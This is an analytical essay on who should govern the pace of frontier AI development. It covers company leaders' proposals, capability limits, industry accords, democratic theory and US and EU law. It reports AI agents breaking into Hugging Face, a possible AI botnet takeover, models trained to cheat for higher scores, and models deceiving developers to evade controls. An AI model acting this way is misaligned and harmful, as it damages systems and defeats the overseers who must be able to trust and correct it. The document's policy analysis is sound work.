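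Amodei's sense of urgency came from his worry in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast depends on capabilities growing quickly while alignment stays about as poor as it was. His case for slowing down rests on that gap, so either better alignment or slower progress would weaken it.

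Anthropic's own six-week delay is small compared with an extra year or two. It would take almost nine such delays to gain one year, and the industry gains little if competitors use the time to catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can set one company back a lot and still give the world very little extra time, which is why Amodei wants companies to slow down together.

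Anthropic has also set itself a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow over time. This rule would slow a runaway process much more than it slows today's development. Two weeks would add only about 8% to the time per generation if each model took six months to build, but would double it if AI could build its successor in two weeks. A chain of models each improving the next could have at most 26 generations a year, however fast the technology became. The rule's effect would depend on what Anthropic counted as a new frontier model, since a company could make many small updates to an old one.

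Amodei wants a law to apply such measures to all frontier companies. His November essay named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. His earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block models with unacceptable risks. Outside testers would examine four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to those four dangers and include protections against political favouritism. He also suggested that private testers could do the work if the government authorised and inspected them.

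In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It is more about how far AI should advance, while Amodei's plan is mainly about how quickly. Altman and Brockman wrote that keeping people in control was a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

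*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles they proposed. The first is to set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable.

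Altman and Brockman wrote that even if developers aligned an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If a system ran a country's power grid well for reasons no engineer could follow, people could still switch it off, but they couldn't judge when they should. Better alignment alone would not solve that problem, so this case for limits is in one respect broader than Amodei's. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

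They considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI and did not call for work to stop. Because the limits would move, how strict the proposal is depends on who moves them and on what evidence. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, read the proposal as a way of saying "there are no limits".

### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

A limit on capability needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece, and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Models in fact work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

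perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

If a model gave each correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing at random from ten words. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. A limit would presumably bar developers from going below some perplexity on an agreed set of texts until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

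Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. Developers can calculate it while still training a model, so they could stop before reaching the limit. It also keeps falling smoothly as models improve, whereas exam scores stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.

But Altman and Brockman want to limit AI's capability relative to people, and perplexity is a poor measure of that. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small language models of the time. AI passed people by this measure years ago, long before it could do most of their work. Someone would still have to decide what level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans.

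Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last and most serious objection is that companies that agreed to limit only perplexity could stay within the limit and put their money into reinforcement learning instead. After pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks such as fixing a program. This can make a model much better at acting in the world without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Capabilities would therefore continue to grow, through the kind of training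 that can teach models to cheat for a higher score.

A developer could also easily game a limit on perplexity, for example by making the model's predictions less confident. This would raise the model's perplexity without removing any of its knowledge. Inspectors with access to the model could catch crude versions of this, so the limit would need something like Amodei's embedded evaluators, and probably limits on other measures as well.

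### What do leaders say about their own authority?

OpenAI's leaders have said for years that the public should have a say. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. For decisions to deploy the most powerful systems, they asked for "strong public oversight", which is weaker than a public decision because the public can oversee a choice that someone else makes.

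OpenAI has addressed the pace of AI development more directly in its more recent statements. It wrote in 2026 that the world needs shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", and Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The November proposal, by contrast, called for other labs to agree to limits, and its two principles did not specify a public institution to set them.

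Amodei told Anderson Cooper in a *60 Minutes* interview, broadcast by CBS on 16 November 2025, that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. "Honestly, no one." He gave this as one reason he had always argued for regulation.

A year later, in November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise may be sincere, but it still leaves the most important judgement to Anthropic. His proposed law would move part of that decision to the government. Until Congress passes something like it, Amodei, who says nobody elected him, continues to decide.

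### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration's main response to the year's incidents left the companies in charge of policing themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

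- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not enter
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent directors that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies largely write the rules. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees the timetable. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October.

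The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December, when the task force and the six signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that deadlines for control standards and board reviews would follow in January. Reuters gave 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls. Auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies agree on the minimum standards to audit against.

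Each company also hires its own auditor. Listed companies hire their own financial auditors too, but those auditors need a licence and a public board inspects them. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits asks who will audit the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in accreditation, but the question is still valid because a company that can choose any auditor may pick a lenient one.

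A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

None of the four layers limits how fast or how far AI may advance. A company whose controls worked and whose board read the reports could satisfy all four and still double its speed. The independent committee could affect the pace at companies where directors have real power, but at Meta and xAI the controlling shareholder can replace directors who object.

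### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to 14 July, when Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

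The companies had wanted the government to take part. The most detailed account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The companies now plan to launch the authority without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

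The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. Setting those qualifications could fill the gap Desai pointed out in the White House Accord, although the companies that need audits would be founding the body that approves the auditors.

Independent auditors would do some of the checking, and the planners are still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some of the planners doubt that it has enough resources. The planners also have not decided which companies would belong. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably not be among the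 first assessed, though standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the largest companies would write rules their smaller competitors could not meet.

The planners have discussed well-known candidates to lead the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until June. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not approached everyone on their list when The Information published its report in September.

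The companies have not announced what would happen if a member broke the rules, and the comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine them or ban them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. A standards authority without legal backing could criticise or expel a company, but the company could go on training models. The authority could fine members only if they had agreed to that in a contract, and a member that expected a large fine could leave.

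## Should company leaders decide?

Critics' arguments against leaving the pace of AI to company leaders support different conclusions. Some are about how well the leaders would decide, so a wiser leader or a better-run company could address those concerns. Others are about whether the leaders have any right to decide.

### The people at risk have no say

Amodei has acknowledged that nobody elected him. This fact supports an objection only if developing frontier AI puts almost everyone at risk of grave harm and people should have a say in whether to take such a risk. If both premises are true, a chief executive who decides alone wrongs everyone else, even if the decision turns out well.

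The second premise is a form of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it back to Roman law. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended an especially broad version. He pointed out that nobody can list the eligible voters in advance, because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes. His solution was to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. In practice, that would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly every important decision.

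The word "possibly" matters for decisions about AI. A company's decision to train a model mostly affects its customers and competitors if nothing goes wrong, but if the model escapes and disables hospital computers, the decision also affects patients who have never heard of the company. Those patients have a claim to be consulted beforehand only if possible effects count.

Goodin and the political scientist Robert Dahl, who popularised the principle, applied it only to governments. Other philosophers extend it to companies and even individuals. Fung and Gray illustrate the case for this with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but only Americans have any legal means of stopping him. An AI developer in San Francisco is in much the same position. The US government is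 too, since a decision by Congress on the pace of AI would affect billions of people who can't vote for its members.

The usual objection is that most private decisions affect outsiders, so the principle would give outsiders a say in too many of them. The political theorist Anna Stilz makes this case in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*. She borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. The woman's answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Organisations have similar freedoms. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, and Stilz doesn't think they were entitled to a say in its admissions policy. By the same reasoning, a software company doesn't need its competitors' permission to release a better product, even if it puts them out of business.

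This reply refutes the broad principle but not a narrower one. Stilz holds that duties of justice limit everyone's freedom to decide, which is why Harvard may choose its students but may not reject them for their race. A company's freedom to run its own business doesn't plausibly include exposing outsiders to catastrophe. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, but that risk is small, and public authorities regulate it through speed limits and licensing rules.

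The mandate argument therefore depends on how serious the danger is. Someone who considers AI an ordinary technology can reject its first premise, but company leaders who have warned of catastrophe can't easily do so.

The argument also doesn't show that people should vote on AI directly. Stilz distinguishes between taking people's interests into account and giving them power over the result. If Peruvian factories polluted Bolivia, a joint vote might not help the Bolivians, because Peru has three times as many people. An international commission that heard both sides could protect them better. People at risk from AI might likewise be safer with a strict regulator than with a referendum. But Stilz's commission would be independent of the factories, so her point doesn't support letting AI companies decide.

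The argument does not favour slowing down either. Anthropic had no more of a public mandate to delay its next model than to train the previous one. A patient who might live longer if AI sped up drug research also has an interest in the decision, and could die because of a delay.

### Leaders gain from speed

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, responded to Amodei's September essay. Karpf believes Amodei's worries are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf argues that Amodei would have put off the sale if he were worried enough.

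A common answer is that company leaders would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have every reason to be careful. That overlooks how much more they gain if things go well. Suppose a purely self-interested person would gain *B* from rapid progress and lose *L* in a catastrophe that has probability *p*. That person favours going ahead whenever *B* is greater than *pL*, or

*p* < *B* / *L*

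If a chief executive and a nurse had the same amount to lose but the executive had a hundred times as much to gain, the executive would accept a risk a hundred times as high. Real leaders have other motives, and great wealth may add little to a rich person's happiness. Still, sharing the danger doesn't give company leaders the same interests as the public.

Karpf's most specific criticism of Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies concerns who would pay them. If the industry pays them, they depend on the people they are checking. Otherwise, they will earn a fraction of what the engineers working beside them earn (Karpf mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000), and many will eventually apply to join the company. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen had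 approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company.

The comparison with Andersen is only partly fair to METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. Fees are therefore not its main weakness. Karpf also quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Andersen failed even though the law requires listed companies to have auditors, and an evaluator that a company can dispense with is in a weaker position than Andersen was.

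Amodei's defenders can reply that he is arguing against his own interest. People usually believe a witness who admits something damaging, and a chief executive who asks the government for power to block his company's products is in a similar position. This defense is strongest for steps Anthropic takes alone, such as its six-week delay, and weaker for laws that bind every developer, because the leading company may benefit from a rule that slows everyone down. Karpf goes further and says all of Amodei's proposals help Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the delay.

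At most, the reply shows that Amodei's warnings are credible. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its court case, even if the judge is honest, partly because nobody else can check how much the shares influenced the decision. A conflict of interest is mainly a reason to expect worse decisions, but it is also a reason not to let the interested party decide at all.

### No company can slow down alone

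Even a leader with no interest in money could lose customers, investors and researchers to competitors if their company slowed down alone. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that the entire industry had incentives to put rapid development first. He concluded that only policy could change them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work despite competition, which critics who use this argument have to explain. Competition evidently leaves company leaders some freedom, especially when their companies are ahead, but so far only enough for short delays.

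Company leaders could agree among themselves, but the US government has made that risky. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. The White House accord approved meetings between the companies, but Austin thinks it resembles an informal antitrust exemption that the administration could withdraw from any agreement it disliked.

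Competition is a reason to give someone the power to bind all the companies at once, but it doesn't settle who should choose how fast they develop AI. If a government enforced a limit that the companies had proposed, they would no longer have to fear being overtaken, yet their leaders would still be deciding for everyone else.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are often the first to know when a company takes a dangerous shortcut. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn". Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their argument that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable. The signers objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking out. Axios' *OpenAI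 insiders' call* (2024) reports that they also wanted better protection for whistleblowers.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether such a check is working. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

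OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

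The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.
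- **Wang** said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

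They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They worried that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, and that OpenAI might use the case to limit METR's access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers' version is much more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in being believed, and employers often say little about dismissals for legal reasons. A company that builds dangerous technology must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets. If these three did, the case isn't evidence that OpenAI punishes caution.

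Even by OpenAI's account, though, its managers could remove METR's main technical contact without explaining why to anyone outside the company. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could look into the matter. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to public authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly protect an employee who says too much to a private evaluator.

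OpenAI can point to outside scrutiny, since METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August. But much of the company's internal safety work depends on its leaders' continued support. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed a team it created in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and moved the seven employees elsewhere. The reorganisation may have been harmless, but nobody outside the company could review the decision.

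Weak internal checks make bad decisions more likely, and stronger ones could fix that. If OpenAI gave its safety researchers secure jobs and gave METR a permanent right of access, its leaders would probably make better decisions, but they would still have no mandate from the public.

### The case for leaving decisions to companies

AI companies' greatest advantage is their knowledge. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. The people who train these systems see failures that never become public and can often tell which safeguards are practical. Without their help, a legislature might set a limit that bans harmless research but allows dangerous research.

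However, part of this advantage comes from secrecy, and a government could reduce it by requiring companies to share what they know. Knowing a risk also doesn't give someone the right to accept it for others. A surgeon knows far better than a patient how likely an operation is to go wrong, but the patient decides whether to have it. Engineers may be able to estimate the chance that an AI system escapes control, but training in machine learning doesn't help them judge whether a cure for dementia would be worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, because that is a question about values. An essay published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, makes a similar point about decisions that companies present as purely technical.

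Altman made a judgement of this second kind when he explained why OpenAI's safety restrictions were looser than Anthropic's. Austin quotes him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to act. Many people would agree that adults should be free to take some risks, but some of the bad things may happen to people who never use ChatGPT.

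Companies can also act faster than governments. An executive who sees an alarming test result can stop a training run that afternoon, while a law might take a year. Amodei cited the slowness of legislation as a reason not to involve governments yet in writing the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. Speed is a good reason to leave urgent decisions to the companies, within limits that others set. Airline captains, for example, may divert a flight without asking anyone, but they must carry as much spare fuel as the regulator requires.

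The argument from ownership is about rights rather than competence. The companies bought their chips, hired willing employees and sell to willing customers. People in a free society don't normally need permission to build something, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to restrict the companies. But property rights don't include a right to endanger the neighbours. A landowner can't build a nuclear reactor on their land without a licence, even with private money and volunteers.

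Some people think existing law is enough. Companies already have to pay for harm they negligently cause, and they aren't allowed to deceive consumers or break into computers. Karpf cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. Liability works well when the harm is limited and the company can pay for it, but badly for catastrophes. A catastrophe could do more damage than the company can pay for, or leave nobody alive to sue. For example, a developer worth $10 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to be careful.

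The danger of state control is probably the strongest argument for leaving many decisions about AI to companies. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a CBS interview in which Amodei said that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". A government also has police and an army, which makes abuse worse. Competing companies at least divide the power among themselves.

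Austin, who wants more democratic control of AI, gives evidence for this fear. The morning after Trump and company leaders signed the White House accord, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. Officials who can praise a company one day and investigate it the next have great power over it, even without a new law.

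Still, preventing a government from owning superintelligence doesn't require leaving companies free to build it. A regulator can forbid a dangerous training run without receiving the model. Clear laws, which courts can enforce against officials as well as companies, would also leave less room for the kind of pressure Austin describes.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

Some writers want the public to take part in far more decisions about AI. The phrase "democratizing AI" can be confusing here. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises the researcher Elizabeth Seger's distinction between four possible meanings: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its benefits, and democratic decisions about it. A company can widen the use of AI by making its chatbot free without making decisions about AI democratically.

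In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five objections to broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Each is a stronger objection to a public vote on every algorithm than to public control over the pace of frontier AI.

His first objection is that calls for participation don't meet a real need for legitimacy. This is convincing for most AI products. A company that recommends songs doesn't govern anyone, so it doesn't need a public mandate. But a decision that puts everyone's life at risk needs a justification that even non-customers can accept.

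The second objection is that public participation duplicates the work of existing government. This is a good argument against a citizens' panel on medical software, which regulators already review. It doesn't apply to the pace of AI development, because no American authority currently sets that pace.

Himmelreich also argues that participation uses resources and so leads to injustice. People with money and free time can attend more meetings than a single parent with two jobs, and might get their way more often. This is a serious problem if the public has to discuss thousands of products. Discussing a few large decisions about speed would take far fewer resources, and organisers could pay people to take part.

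The fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted and would create new problems. Voters may well neglect foreigners and future generations, who both have a lot at stake in AI. Company leaders have no obvious advantage here, since neither group elects them or buys their products today.

Finally, Himmelreich considers participation the wrong response to the injustices that make people demand it. If a bank's algorithm discriminates against black applicants, they need a fair algorithm and a court that will enforce the law. A vote might even go against them. But critics of company leaders complain that a few people are making a decision that belongs to everyone, and giving others a share in the decision directly remedies that.

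Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the executive and administrative bodies that already make decisions for the public. He doesn't conclude that companies should be left alone. For frontier AI, his proposal would mean a better regulator, perhaps one that holds open hearings and publishes its reasons. His paper is therefore a stronger argument against referendums and mass consultation than against taking decisions about the pace of AI away from companies. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, respond to sceptics more generally and identify eight of their arguments as misconceptions.

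### Austin's three tests

Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Company leaders are not representative in the ordinary sense, since the public has no part in choosing them.

They do better on transparency, though outsiders still learn little about models that companies use only internally. Full openness would be undesirable, because a detailed account of how a model could help make a biological weapon might help someone make one.

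Most company leaders answer to a board, but none answer to the public. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not change this because, as Austin notes, no public agency would oversee it.

The Trump administration passes the first test more easily than the companies because voters elected the president, but its dealings with the companies do worse on the other two. Austin objects that the current arrangements were made in private meetings, without a vote in Congress or a transparent process. Moving a decision from a company's board to private White House meetings would make it only somewhat more democratic.

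The tests measure whether a decision-maker has a good claim to decide, and only indirectly how good its decisions will be. Openness also improves the decisions, because outsiders can correct mistakes they can see. But a body could pass all three tests and still set a pace that is reckless or unnecessarily slow.

### Could the public consent to AI that replaces people?

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build advanced AI, and that most talk of democratic AI skips this question. Amodei has described AI as a general substitute for human labour, not just for particular jobs. Lovely argues that building such a technology is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, because no one voted for it "nor would they if given the chance". Companies ask the public only how to adjust the technology, as when Anthropic invited about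 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's principles and remained free to ignore their input.

This is partly a claim about procedure and partly a prediction, and the claim about procedure is stronger. If everyone's livelihood is at stake, letting people choose the details is a poor substitute for letting them choose whether the project goes ahead. The prediction might be right, since most American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. But many people also want the medical advances AI may bring, and nobody has held a vote in which people had to weigh both. If a country did vote to build human-replacing AI, building it there would not be undemocratic. Lovely's evidence therefore counts against the way companies are building it, but doesn't show that democratic consent is impossible.

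Defenders of the companies can answer that democracies rarely vote on inventions in advance, and held no referendum on the steam engine or the internet. Legislatures left people free to build them and regulated the results, and Congress could still ban human-replacing AI. But voters' silence is weak evidence of consent when most of them rank AI low among their concerns, and regulating afterwards works only if a society can still change course.

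Another reply is that majorities shouldn't always get their way. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against an idea of democracy in which the majority's values shape all of society and minorities have to go along. In a democracy, a Christian majority may not force others to attend church. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, likewise argues that even an ideal democracy should not vote on everything. These are good reasons not to ban a technology merely because most people dislike it, but they don't cover a project that might take away other people's jobs or lives. People normally aren't free to ignore the majority when they put others at such risk.

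Consent also can't require everyone to agree, because someone would object to any speed, including a complete stop. The most anyone can ask for is a fair procedure whose result binds people who disagree. Amodei accepts this in principle. Replying to a report that some people at Anthropic wanted humanity to give up some decisions to AI, he wrote that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes".

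Lovely's best argument against Amodei is that democratic oversight may come too late. In the CBS interview, Amodei said that joint oversight by democratic governments "would be the work of years", but he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, companies will make the most important decision before the public can take part in it.

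## What can elected governments do?

In autumn 2026, the elected president of the United States opposed slowing AI down, while most people polled and several company leaders wanted a slowdown. Leaving the decision to the government would therefore have led to the opposite of what the public said it wanted.

Trump's position can be democratic even though polls go against it, because voters elect a president partly to use his judgement and polls are not binding. But his election did not give him a mandate on the pace of AI. Voters in 2024 chose between two candidates who differed on immigration, prices and much else, so a vote for Trump is almost no evidence of what the voter thought of frontier AI. He also can't run for a third term, so voters who dislike his AI policy can only punish his party.

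### President, statute or referendum

A president can act fastest. In summer 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend two models without a new law. But a president can reverse such a policy just as quickly, and may never explain it in public. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, Trump wrote that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", a safeguard that would last only as long as he held office and kept his judgement.

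A statute takes longer because both houses of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override his veto. In return, opponents can argue against it in public, courts can enforce it, and it binds later presidents.

In a referendum, people vote on a single question, so their view of AI doesn't get mixed up with their view of immigration. The United States has no national referendum, but many states and towns hold their own. In November 2026, voters went against the AI industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results in ten states to worries about electricity costs and local control, as well as the rapid growth of AI infrastructure.

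Those votes decided where companies may build, not how fast AI should advance. A developer that one county rejects can try another. If enough counties refused, training would become slower and more expensive, but by an amount nobody had chosen.

### What could a law control?

| Instrument | What it controls | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing before training | Whether a company may start building a model | No such licence in the US or the EU |
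| Testing before release | When customers get a model | The EU requires developers to test the most capable models; federal testing in the US is voluntary |
| Reporting duties | What officials know | In force in California and the EU; New York's begin in January 2027 |
| Liability | What a company pays after it causes harm | Ordinary negligence law; a Senate draft would add a specific duty |
| Pause by statute | Whether anyone may develop systems above some level | Proposed in Congress |

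Licensing and a pause would cover internal prototypes like the one that helped break into Hugging Face, because they apply before or during training. Reporting duties alone don't slow development, but the stronger measures depend on them, since officials can't stop a training run they don't know about. Liability lets companies set their own pace but makes their mistakes more expensive.

Senators have been negotiating a bill that combines several of these instruments. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would place AI firms under a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. If a model caused harm, a court could ask whether a sensible developer would have released it, even if its developer had broken no specific rule.

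The draft would also override state AI laws (preemption). An earlier draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do so for only three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. But Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law, so preemption would reduce safety unless the federal law were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

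Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's remain in place.

### The laws of California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Finally, they must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which gives officials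 some information about the work that is hardest for outsiders to see.

The law has gaps, though. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not when this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. So it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the heaviest duties.

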